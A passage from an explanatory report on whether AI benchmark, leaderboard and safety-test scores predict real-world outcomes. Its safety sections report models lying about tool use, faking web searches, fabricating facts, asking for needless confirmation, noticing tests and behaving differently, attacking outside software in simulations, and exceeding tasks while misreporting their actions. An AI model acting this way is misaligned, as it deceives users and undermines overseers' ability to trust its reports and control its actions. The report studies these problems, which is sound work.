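The variance of the rewards depends on the language model as well as the reward model. If a language model never writes the kinds of answers that a reward model separates clearly, its answers will all get similar rewards and it will learn slowly. Razin and colleagues tested four public reward models with RewardBench scores from 65.4 to 90.9 and found that the best one differed from one language model to another, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every language model. The reward model that scored 65.4 gave the widest spread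 of rewards, and training with it raised its rewards the most, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest real improvement.

The mismatched reward models in the experiment by Malik and colleagues may have failed for a similar reason, though variance hasn't been shown to be the cause. Three were built from a Llama model instead of a Tulu model, and they did worse than the other two, which were built from Tulu but trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own language model instead of using that reward model itself.

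### Reward models that explain their verdicts

Some newer reward models are language models that write out a comparison of two answers. They can reach the right verdict for a bad reason, which ordinary accuracy doesn't detect. *R-Align* (2026) found that accuracy was only weakly correlated with the quality of the models trained with these reward models. A score that also checked their reasoning had a correlation of 0.947 with that quality on one set of test pairs. The same paper proposed the score, so an independent replication would be valuable.

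Reasoning can improve a judge's accuracy without making it better for training language models. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained judges of creative writing in five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. "Thinking" judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and "answer-only" judges gave only the verdict. The researchers used a 32-billion-parameter judge as the standard for both the smaller judges' accuracy and the quality of stories written by language models trained with those judges. The language models learned through a version of DPO that keeps collecting new answers as the model changes.

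The thinking judges were more accurate at every size. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, language models trained with the answer-only judges reached a higher peak rating. With judges and language models of 4 billion parameters, the peaks were 961 with the answer-only judge and 803 with the thinking judge. The model trained with the thinking judge had fallen to 501 by the end of the main experiment. A model trained with an off-the-shelf thinking judge finished higher, at 542, although that judge was only 60% accurate, compared with 83% for the specially trained one. Some thinking judges saved partway through training also worked better than later, more accurate versions.

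This doesn't show that reasoning makes judges worse for training, because the two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods. The 32-billion-parameter judge was an answer-only model trained in the same way as the smaller ones, so it may have shared some of their preferences. It agreed with Reddit users' votes on 79% of pairs of human-written stories, but how often it agrees with people about the trained models' stories is unknown. A small follow-up by Raychev and colleagues with a different AI judge was inconclusive.

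## Single intelligence indices on AI leaderboards

Developers can compare reward models by using each one to train a copy of the same language model. People choosing a language model can seldom run such an experiment, so many consult a leaderboard, which often ranks models by a single "intelligence" score. These scores separate strong models from weak ones well, but there is little evidence that they predict anything outside the tests. Two recent models a few points apart may also rank in the opposite order on another index.

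### An average and a fitted scale

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of benchmark scores. Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models, runs the benchmarks itself under standard conditions. The table gives the benchmarks and their weights in version 5.0.1, from November 2026, as listed in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

| Category | Input | What the models do | Weight |
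|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Business projects with thousands of source files | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across simulated office software | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Code changes to open-source projects | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks in a command-line terminal | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific tasks in a terminal | 15% |
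| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Difficult physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience, accuracy | Factual questions | 10% |
| | AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | Avoiding false answers | 5% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Very hard academic questions | 10% |

The weights reflect Artificial Analysis's choice of categories, not how well each input predicts an outcome. An input's effect on the index also depends on how it is scaled. AA-Briefcase, which has a weight of 15%, produces an Elo rating, a number calculated from head-to-head comparisons, as in chess. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000 to get a score between 0 and 1, so a lead of 100 Elo points adds 0.05 × 15, or 0.75 points, to the index. If it divided by 1,000 instead, the same lead would add 1.5 points, although the official weight would still be 15%.

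The Epoch Capabilities Index has no chosen weights. Epoch AI, a research institute, assumes that each model has one capability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, a, which measures how sharply scores rise with capability. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

and the index uses the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores.

The formula can compare models that took different tests. If every slope is 1, and model A scores 73% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 1 while model B scores 50% on one with a difficulty of 3, the formula gives A a capability of 2 and B a capability of 3, even though A has the higher score. The difficulties have to be estimated from other models that took both tests. Ho and colleagues, who published the method in 2025, linked 38 benchmarks and 179 models this way, according to Zhu.

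Benchmarks that have become too easy also lose influence automatically, because a score near 100% hardly changes with capability. For benchmarks with the same slope, a small increase in C raises an expected score of 50% about 13 times as much as one of 98%. The method's main weakness is that it assumes only one capability. If a model is excellent at coding and poor at physics, the fit gives it a value in between and treats the difference as error.

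### One model, several scores

Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, scored 61 on the Intelligence Index at its release, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. In August its score was 63, after an update that Artificial Analysis (2026) said had slightly raised scores by making the grading more reliable. In September, when Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.3, it was 51. Two of its competitors fell by similar amounts:

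| Model | July (version 4.1) | September (version 4.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 47 |

Opus 5's total score fell by 12 points after August, and 4 of those points came from replacing Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the harder Terminal-Bench 4.0. Opus 5 scored 89% on the old version and 49% on the new one, which has a weight of 10% in the total.

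Between June and November, Artificial Analysis replaced or revised all nine of the index's inputs. Artificial Analysis (2026) said it dropped GPQA Diamond, a science test, because models had "saturated" it, meaning the best ones scored too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. The company also wanted more questions or answers that developers can't see and train on. These made up 20% of the index's weight in version 4.1 and 60% in version 5.

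The three models in the table stayed in the same order after the changes, but the gaps between other models changed. According to *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, the best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader on version 4.3 and 12 points behind on version 5. The 12-point figure counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weight, although its developer had not yet released the weights. The best models already available to download were 26 points behind. The report says the gap widened because hidden questions removed an advantage some models had gained by practising on public ones. That may be right, but version 5 also gave more weight to tasks in which models act as agents, and the total scores don't show how much each change contributed.

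Raschka (2026) includes Artificial Analysis's index scores in his gallery of language models. In his guide to the scores, *AA Intelligence Index*, he warns that score differences between versions of the index may reflect the tests as much as the models, so he stores the version and date with every score. Artificial Analysis has since added a separate Progress Index, based on Epoch's method, to compare models released since November 2022.

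The choice of index can also reverse the order of models. In July, Artificial Analysis ranked the three models in the table with Opus 5 first, Fable 5 second and GPT-5.6 Sol third. Epoch ranked Sol first, Fable 5 second with 161 and Opus 5 third with 159. On Epoch's software engineering version, Opus 5 and Fable 5 tied at 161. These gaps are too small to justify choosing one model over another.

### A general factor that tracks release date

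Averaging very different tests makes more sense if they mostly measure the same thing. Zhu examined this using scores that Artificial Analysis had published by 6 July 2026 on twelve benchmarks. Four, which Zhu calls "economic", imitate paid work: GDPval (professional tasks), Terminal-Bench 2.1, and the customer-service tests τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking. The other eight cover academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents and following instructions. Of 548 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting, 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks. A few models therefore appear more than once.

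Configurations that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the rest. The average rank correlation between two benchmarks was 0.79, and every pair correlated positively. The *first principal component*, the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance, accounted for 79.4% of the total. These two findings are nearly equivalent, because if k benchmarks all correlate at r, the first component's share is (1 + (k − 1)r)/k, which is 81% for twelve benchmarks at 0.79. When benchmarks are this strongly correlated, moderate changes to their weights will seldom reorder models that are far apart.

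Zhu also used factor analysis, which sets aside the variation specific to each benchmark. In a three-factor solution, the first factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that benchmarks shared. Release date explained about half of the variation between models on that factor (R² = 0.505).

Like model size, release date can inflate the correlation between two benchmarks. If the benchmarks correlate at 0.79 and each correlates at 0.71 with release date, their partial correlation controlling for release date is (0.79 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.58.

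When Zhu removed the date trend from every benchmark, the first factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. Zhu had predicted a fall of at least 15 points and reported the 14.9-point fall as a failed prediction. The 95% interval runs from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. With only one configuration per model, the fall was 24.1 points.

Removing the date trend matters to a buyer comparing models from the same month, though it doesn't give a truer measure of ability, because the trend includes real progress. In a larger set of 409 configurations, Zhu's clustering methods found two groups. The weaker group had an average Intelligence Index of 13.7 and a median release date of September 2025, compared with 37.1 and March 2026 for the stronger group. An index can easily separate those groups and still rank the models within one of them poorly.

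### Why two tests of the economic benchmarks disagreed

Zhu then tested whether the economic benchmarks measure anything that the others don't. A structural test showed no separate economic factor, but in a predictive test, several factors forecast economic scores better than a single index did.

Zhu tested the structure with *parallel analysis*, which keeps a factor only if it explains more variance than it would in random data of the same size. The 12 benchmarks each contribute one unit of variance. The first factor explained 9.53 units, far above its threshold of 1.79, and the second explained 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. Only one factor passed, both before and after Zhu removed the date trend.

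That threshold is hard to meet when the first component is so large. The first component left only 2.47 units for the other eleven, so the second would have needed 64% of that remainder to pass. Researchers using other data and rules have found more factors. Zhu cites one analysis that found three factors among 29 language models and another that found eight among 60.

When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks were most closely tied to the same one. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, was also most closely tied to that factor. Its link was stronger than those of τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking, so the label "economic" fits that factor only loosely.

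To test prediction, Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, using either their average or three factors calculated from them. Zhu tested the predictions on configurations left out of the fit. With scores rescaled to a variance of 1, the mean squared error on the economic benchmarks was 0.037 lower with the three factors than with the average (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). The typical error fell from 0.47 to 0.43 standard deviations, and R² rose from 0.77 to 0.81.

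Both results can be correct, because a second dimension may be too weak to pass the threshold in parallel analysis but still improve predictions a little. The improvement doesn't show that economic benchmarks measure a separate ability, though. Three factors helped slightly more with the other eight benchmarks, where the average gain was 0.048. When Zhu hid Terminal-Bench 2.1, the related Terminal-Bench Hard was still among the predictors, so the factors may have helped partly by giving more weight to benchmarks closely related to the hidden one.

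The result also depends on the prediction method. The 0.037 comes from ridge regression, and elastic net, another linear method, gave 0.036. But with random forests and gradient boosting, which combine many decision trees, the three factors increased the error by 0.23 and 0.18. A decision tree splits the cases on one input at a time, for instance by whether factor 2 is above 0.5, and predicts the average of each resulting group. That works tolerably well when the only input is an overall average. When overall ability is spread across three factors, linear methods calculate their weighted sum directly, but a tree needs many splits to approximate it, and each fit had fewer than 80 configurations to learn from.

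The linear results deserve more trust, because the trees also made larger errors when they used the average alone. However, Zhu's plan did not specify which method would decide the question, so the finding is less secure than its narrow interval suggests. It is also unclear why the first factor alone explained only 11% of the variance in economic scores when the plain average explained 77%, since a factor representing general ability should have done about as well as the average. Zhu notes that the data determine the leading factor only weakly, so the one used for prediction may not be the general factor described earlier.

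### Outcomes outside the leaderboard

Zhu's study uses benchmark scores to predict other benchmark scores, so it can't show whether any benchmark predicts how well a model works for its users. One company ran all twelve tests. If some models had trained on similar questions, their scores could be too high on several tests at once, and the tests would still predict one another. The two pandemic preparedness indices also agreed closely with each other but didn't predict low death counts in early 2020.

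GDPval comes closest to measuring work output in these data, because models produce finished files for professional tasks and judges compare the results. Three factors from the other benchmarks explained 88% of the variation in GDPval scores. But in the version that Artificial Analysis runs, the judges are language models, which may favor the same qualities that raise scores on other benchmarks. GDPval was also an input to the Intelligence Index until version 5, so the index from that period partly reflects the GDPval scores it is compared with. Zhu cites a 2026 study by Wan and colleagues in which benchmarks for particular occupations predicted GDPval scores at least as well as general benchmarks in most comparisons. The study covered ten models, too few to detect any but very large differences.

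In *AgentPulse*, Gao, Wang and Yu (2026) used measures of adoption as the outcome. They collected data on 50 AI agents, such as coding assistants and tools that operate a web browser. Each agent has a benchmark score, which is the average of its published results on up to five tests, and a sentiment score, which software calculates from what people write about the agent online. For the 35 agents with public code on GitHub, a code-sharing site, they compared both scores with the number of stars (bookmarks) each project had from users.

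| Predictor | Rank correlation with GitHub stars |
|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 0.40 |
| Sentiment | 0.31 |
| Both combined | 0.52 |

A correlation of 0.40 means roughly that in 63% of pairs of agents, the one with the better benchmark score had more stars. With 35 agents, the 95% interval runs from about 0.08 to 0.65, so the improvement to 0.52 could easily be noise. The combined score also correlated at 0.49 with the number of questions about an agent on Stack Overflow, a help site for programmers. Its correlation with installations in the code editor VS Code was 0.44, but 24 of the 35 agents had no installations.

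The combined score's sentiment component uses posts from GitHub Discussions and Stack Overflow, although Gao and colleagues describe the score as free of GitHub data. These posts make up about 5% of the 15,000 texts, so the overlap probably explains little. The correlation for benchmarks alone avoids this overlap but has two other problems. Agents with no published benchmark results got a neutral score of 0.5, so part of the 0.40 correlation may reflect a difference between agents that have results and agents that don't. Stars also accumulate over years, and many may be older than the benchmark scores that supposedly predict them. Popularity may also help a project attract the people and money it needs to do well on benchmarks.

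Across all 50 agents, benchmark scores correlated at only 0.05 with a broader measure of adoption based on stars, downloads and installations. Gao and colleagues conclude that capability doesn't predict adoption, but the measure is unsuitable for commercial products. ChatGPT, for example, has no measured adoption. OpenAI Codex had the second-best result on SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, but an adoption score of zero because it had no public code, package or extension to count.

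Even perfect usage figures would be a doubtful measure of quality, because usage also depends on availability and price. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), Claude Fable 5 led the Intelligence Index by four points in June 2026 but was unavailable at the time. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium* reports that Fable 5 cost $3.48 per task on an index of strategy and operations work, compared with $0.03 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored 12 points lower. A company may choose the cheaper model even if it agrees that the other is better. If good models tend to be expensive, usage could have zero correlation with an index that measures quality perfectly.

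Blind votes avoid much of this problem because price shouldn't influence them. In July 2026, Fable 5 led the main rankings for text, code and agents on Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), and it also led the indices from Artificial Analysis. But agreement about one leading model is weak evidence. OpenAI's best model ranked only tenth for text on Arena, though it was near the top of the Intelligence Index. Votes on chat answers and an index of long technical tasks may measure different things.

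### When one number is enough

A single index is good enough for a rough first selection. Because the benchmarks correlate strongly, a model that scores 50 will probably do better than one that scores 20 on most similar tasks. An index can also show how fast models are improving, if its scale stays the same or its builders link old tests to new ones. Trends depend more than rankings do on which benchmarks are included. Zhu built a price index for AI services from benchmark scores and then removed the benchmarks suspected of leaking into training data. The ranking of models barely changed (a correlation of 0.998), but the index moved by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of about 1.6.

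Separate scores are necessary when the models are close or the job is specific. In the data Raschka collected in November, Mistral Large 4 scored 26.0 overall, but 40.6 for knowledge work and 13.0 for science. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 12 points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, overall on version 5, but had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Buyers also need scores for the reasoning setting they will pay for. IT之家 reported that Opus 5.5 gained 23 points between its lowest and highest reasoning settings, while the cost per task rose from $0.98 to $10.04.

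An average can also hide a serious fault. Opus 5 scored 5 points higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on the index in July, although its hallucination rate had risen by 14 points to 50%. Hallucination then had a weight of 4%, so the increase lowered the total by only about half a point. Hallucination matters far more than that weight implies to someone who uses a model to look up medical doses.

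Indices for particular professions are a compromise. *Capability Indexes Methodology*, from Artificial Analysis, describes several that weight each capability by how often it appears in a field's real tasks. The finance and accounting index, for example, gives 30% to agentic knowledge work and 25% to business knowledge. These weights make an index more relevant to the job, but they are not evidence that it predicts the quality of work. Separate indices also don't always change which model a buyer would choose. When Artificial Analysis launched six of them in July, Fable 5 came first in all six. The order of the models below it varied considerably by field, so the indices mattered mostly to buyers who wanted a cheaper model.

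## Safety tests and behaviour after release

Most safety benchmarks count how often a model refuses harmful requests or resists attempts to trick it. Developers use these scores to help decide whether to release a model, so the scores should predict how the model behaves after release. A harassment test, for example, should predict how many of 100,000 answers to real users will contain harassment, or at least whether a new model will produce more of it than the old one did.

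Few published studies check whether safety tests predict how a model behaves after release. In the most direct comparison, from OpenAI, a set of deliberately difficult prompts correctly predicted the direction of large changes in behaviour in only 7 of 13 cases. Replaying real conversations with the new model worked better, but for GPT-5.4 it was no more accurate overall than assuming no change.

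### From refusals to harmful answers

A refusal rate doesn't show how often users will get harmful answers, because that also depends on how often they ask for them. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, propose multiplying the two:

estimated rate = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests of that kind

They apply this to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. The shares come from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT.

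| Kind of request | Refusal rate | Share of requests | Harmful answers per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1.1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 6.9 |

The model fails about twice as often on hate as on self-harm on the benchmark, and an estimated six times as often in real use. This estimate assumes that real requests are as hard to refuse as the benchmark's. Counting harmful answers also doesn't measure the harm they cause, and Yu and colleagues point out that halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the damage.

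Their review of 210 safety benchmarks suggests that few could support such an estimate. About 79% used pass-or-fail rates as their main or only measure. Only 36 distinguished degrees of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the distinctions. And 81% tested only for kinds of failure their builders had defined in advance.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five people who had developed safety benchmarks. Several didn't know whether anyone used their work. Those in industry said that their own companies relied on red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), user logs and user feedback, not on published benchmarks. Five interviews can't show how common this is, but developers who get no data from deployed systems can't check their benchmarks against how those systems behave.

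Companies collect plenty of data after a release. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) argues that most of it, such as clicks and completed tasks, measures whether a product meets the company's goals and can't validate claims about alignment. A general quality score can also miss safety problems. In *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), a quality index for one deployed agent rose by 0.20 standard deviations after an update, while the rate of critical failures rose by 4.7 percentage points. The comparison rests on four batches of data, so it is little more than an illustration.

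### Replaying real conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's method of testing a new model on conversations that people had with the previous one. The method builds on work OpenAI published in December 2025. The researchers cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next answer. An AI grader checks the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hate to lying about the use of tools, and the share of bad answers is the forecast. After the release, the same grader checks the new model's real answers.

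OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covers about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. Its main comparison is with "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. According to the paper, OpenAI uses these prompts for launch decisions and for the system cards it publishes with each model.

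Challenging Prompts cover nine kinds of forbidden content, which gives 27 changes between successive models. In 13 of these, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of the 13, and Challenging Prompts predicted 7. Three of the six that Challenging Prompts missed were on extremism, where every model failed on 0% of the prompts, so the test couldn't register any change. In the five cases where only one method was right, it was always the simulation. If the two methods were equally good, a split that lopsided would occur about one time in 16.

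Over the whole series, results on the prompts could be badly misleading about real use. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, failures on the hate prompts fell from 11.7% to 5.7%, but hateful answers in real use rose from 11 to 39 per 100,000.

Forecasting the rate is harder than forecasting whether it will rise or fall. The table gives some results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 answers. "Calculator hacking" means using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search.

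| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Harassment | 56 | 37 | 63 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The simulation predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly. But its forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21, while reusing GPT-5.2's rate as the forecast would have been off by a factor of three.

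Reusing the old model's rates works about as well as the simulation. Across all 20 behaviours, the published figures give a median error of about a factor of 1.5 for both methods. The simulation was closer on 11 behaviours, but its average accuracy was no better by the measure Williams and colleagues had chosen in advance (p = 0.66). Among the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer on 8. But that comparison favours the simulation, because reusing the old rates is bound to be wrong by at least that factor on all 11, and nobody knows before a release which behaviours will change that much.

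Across 60 pairs from three releases, forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Almost any sensible forecast would do well on this measure, because some behaviours are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, observed rates had a correlation of about 0.88 with the simulation's forecasts and 0.87 with GPT-5.2's rates.

OpenAI calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts pre-registered, but Williams and colleagues registered a first set before the release and replaced it six weeks later, after improving the simulation. Nobody on the team had yet looked at the outcomes. The first set did not beat Challenging Prompts significantly (p = 0.13), but the second did (p = 0.006). The researchers then found a mistake that had made Challenging Prompts look worse. Correcting it raised the second p-value to 0.047, and they don't present that result as confirmatory.

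Most of the largest errors seem to be fixable. When the researchers ran GPT-5.4 on its own users' conversations, the rates still differed from those in real use, so the simulated environment must have differed from the product. They had generated the answers with different software from the live product's, and say they have since fixed this. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

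The "observed" rates also come from an AI grader. If the grader misses some kind of harassment, it will miss it both before and after the release, and the forecast will still look accurate. The data exclude business customers, the coding product Codex, conversations with attachments, and anyone who didn't let OpenAI use their chats to improve its models.

### Old public conversations

Researchers outside the company don't have its users' conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the same method on about 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. For each of 18 behaviours, they ranked five OpenAI models twice, by how often the behaviour occurred on WildChat and by how often it occurred in real use. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.57. That is useful to an outsider who wants to know which model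 does something least, although all five models come from one company.

Six of the behaviours involve agents, which carry out long tasks with tools. The method's errors on these were about 37 times as large as on the rest. WildChat contains mostly short chats, in which a model has few chances to lie about a tool or about having finished a job.

Recorded conversations are also hard to replay when an agent has to edit files or query a website. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses, using 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' work with coding agents. When that model had access to the original code and past tool responses, an AI judge could hardly tell its imitations from real records. GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often in the imitations as in real work. That is encouraging, but the model tested was the same one that had produced the records. The paper gives forecasts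 for the next model, GPT-5.5, but no observed rates to compare them with.

### Forecasting from the training data

*Fine-tuning* is further training on a small set of examples, and examples with one narrow flaw can make a model misbehave much more broadly. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether anyone could predict this before fine-tuning by reading the examples. Each question names a model, a dataset and a failure such as deception, and asks whether fine-tuning will make that failure significantly more common.

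The best forecaster combines four numbers. Two are scores, based on an AI auditor's report on the dataset, for how coherently the data pushes towards the failure and how broadly it pushes towards misbehaviour in general. The other two are how often that failure had appeared in earlier experiments and how often the model showed it before fine-tuning. The forecaster had an AUC of 0.80 on 426 new cases, whose models and datasets were not used to fit it. Leading language models given only a description of the case and some sample data scored between 0.48 and 0.65. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 0.785 when it was also given the four numbers, so most of the forecaster's advantage came from those numbers.

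Chen and colleagues measured the outcome with a test, which they call a proxy for real behaviour. It has 200 multiple-choice questions for each failure, and each question has one misaligned answer. When they used the forecaster to remove suspicious examples from a dataset, all four models fine-tuned on the remaining examples chose fewer misaligned answers than after training on the full dataset. But as with the sexism questionnaire, better answers on the test were not good evidence of better behaviour. When an automated auditor held long conversations with one of the models, GPT-4.1, the benefit was too small to distinguish from noise.

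### "Safetywashing"

In 2024, Ren and colleagues popularised the term "safetywashing" for presenting gains in general capability as gains in safety. They used standard benchmarks to calculate capability scores for many models, then correlated these with the models' scores on safety benchmarks. Scores on many of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked capability, including those on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions.

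When scores on a safety test correlate highly with capability, the test adds little to what capability scores already predict, and a developer can improve the score without doing any work on safety. The correlation doesn't make the test wrong, since more capable models may really be more truthful.

In later OpenAI data reported by Williams and colleagues, six of nine rates of forbidden content were higher for GPT-5.4 than for GPT-5, including those for harassment and sexual content, and three were lower. If safety came automatically with capability, GPT-5.4 should have produced less forbidden content. Changes in OpenAI's rules or in users' requests may explain some of the rises, but a test that mainly measured capability would still have predicted the wrong direction for most of these behaviours.

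The problem may also affect newer tests. Sheahan and Carroll used an AI judge to look for any kind of misalignment in 15 models' answers to WildChat prompts. They compared the resulting ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool that stages artificial conversations to provoke deception and other serious failures. The rankings had a correlation of 0.97 across the 11 models that appeared in both.

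Strangely, ordinary chats, some of them only a greeting, reproduce the results of a test for sabotage and deception. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that WildChat may measure a broad safety trait that extends to serious failures. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may depend largely on common faults such as made-up facts, in which case both tests measure general quality. The second explanation seems more likely, because common faults will dominate an overall score unless its designers prevent that.

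### Harms too rare to count

GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers about self-harm at a rate of 3.7 per 100,000. At that rate, a test with 1,000 ordinary requests would have a 96% chance of finding no unsafe answers. OpenAI says its simulation can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure happened once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million would have about a 10% chance of including one.

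Test builders therefore choose prompts that are likely to cause failures, but the resulting scores don't predict the failure rate in real use, and no single conversion factor could make them do so. GPT-5.4 failed on 16.9% of the challenging prompts about violence, about 1,200 times its rate in real use. For sexual content, the test's failure rate was about 60 times the real one. For non-violent crime, the model failed on none of the prompts, yet it gave 11 bad answers per 100,000 in real use.

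Evaluators could address this by including more risky conversations and giving each one less weight. If one kind of conversation makes up 0.1% of real use and 50% of the test, each of its failures counts as 1/500 of a failure. Williams and colleagues suggest this method for future versions. It won't reveal failures that depend on a new ability, because people had no reason to ask the old model for something it couldn't do.

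### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently with real users. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the records from ordinary tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. According to OpenAI, it classified 5.1% of simulated conversations, which replay real ones, as tests, so replaying real conversations seems to remove most of the clues that a conversation is a test.

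A model that can recognise a test when asked may not act on that recognition. Williams and colleagues also looked for reasoning in which the model mentioned, without being asked, that its alignment might be being tested. They found it in 1.2% to 26.8% of alignment tests, depending on the type of test, and in 0.018% of real conversations. This reasoning was also judged to have affected the model's decisions more often in alignment tests than in simulated conversations.

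A model that suspects it is being tested might behave well because it expects to be graded, or take risks because it thinks nothing is real. The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model carried out a simulated attack on outside software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute noted that awareness of the simulation could have influenced the model, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. The 29.2% rate is a good reason for concern about the model, but it doesn't predict how often customers' agents will carry out attacks.

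### Models that stay unreleased

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which were not named, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. It sometimes went beyond its assigned task without asking and gave inaccurate accounts of its actions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

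The decision may well have prevented harm, but it also means that nobody can compare those two scores with the model's behaviour among customers. If the tests exaggerated the danger, nobody will find out while the model remains unreleased.

Releasing only the models that do well on safety tests distorts any later study of whether the tests work. Suppose a developer gives ten models risk scores from 1 to 10 and releases only the five with the lowest scores, and all five behave equally well. The available data will show no relationship between score and behaviour, and would look the same whether the other five models were harmless or disastrous. This problem, called range restriction, also affects studies of driving tests, because there are no accident records for people who fail.

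A test's warning can also change the outcome without stopping the release. If a test predicts a high rate of some behaviour and the developer retrains the model, the rate after release may be low, and the test will look inaccurate even though it was useful. OpenAI reports that it built tests from failures it had seen in a long-running model, and that improving performance on those tests led to safer behaviour in production. Checking this claim would require knowing what the model would have done without the changes.

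Fixing one fault may make another worse. GPT-6.1 Astra was less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, and OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. An index that averaged scores for persistence and unauthorised actions could have shown no change. OpenAI could still run the shelved model on recorded conversations, but that would only produce another forecast of how it would behave after release.

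## Why the scores failed, compared across the cases

A correlation of 0.1 can come from a useless test, a good test checked against badly recorded outcomes, or a good test tried on models that hardly differ. The table gives the most likely cause of the weak correlation in each of the six cases.

| Case | Score | Outcome | Number of cases | Strength of prediction | Composite or single | Likeliest cause of weakness |
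|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Health Security Index | Countries' preparedness for epidemics | COVID-19 deaths | 20 to 177 countries | In 20 European countries, +0.52 (the wrong direction) early on and −0.55 by July 2021 | Composite | Badly counted deaths; differences in age and income |
| Attitude questionnaires | Answers on sexism, racism and morality | Reference letters, housing tips, moral advice | 16 models | Negative to weakly positive | Single | Answers reflect what training taught models to say |
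| Commonsense benchmarks | Everyday knowledge | Eight other language tasks | 23 models | R² of 0.48 at best, below 0 at worst | Single, and averages of four | Benchmarks mostly measure general ability; some tasks are tiny |
| Reward-model benchmarks | Accuracy at picking the better answer | Quality of the language model after training | 17 reward models | 0.72, but −0.72 without the three weakest | Composite | Accuracy ignores the size of reward gaps and the match with the language model |
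| Intelligence indices | Average result on hard tests | Usefulness outside the tests | 35 AI agents | 0.40 with GitHub stars | Composite | Nobody has a good measure of the outcome |
| Safety tests | Failures on difficult prompts | Misbehaviour after release | 13 large changes in behaviour | Right direction in 7 of 13 | Single | Prompts unlike ordinary use |

The strengths are on different scales, so they can't be used to rank the cases. The score for the 35 agents was a simple average of published results, not one of the leaderboard indices. Each of the five AI rows is based on 13 to 35 data points, so chance is a possible alternative to every explanation in the last column.

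### A test of something else

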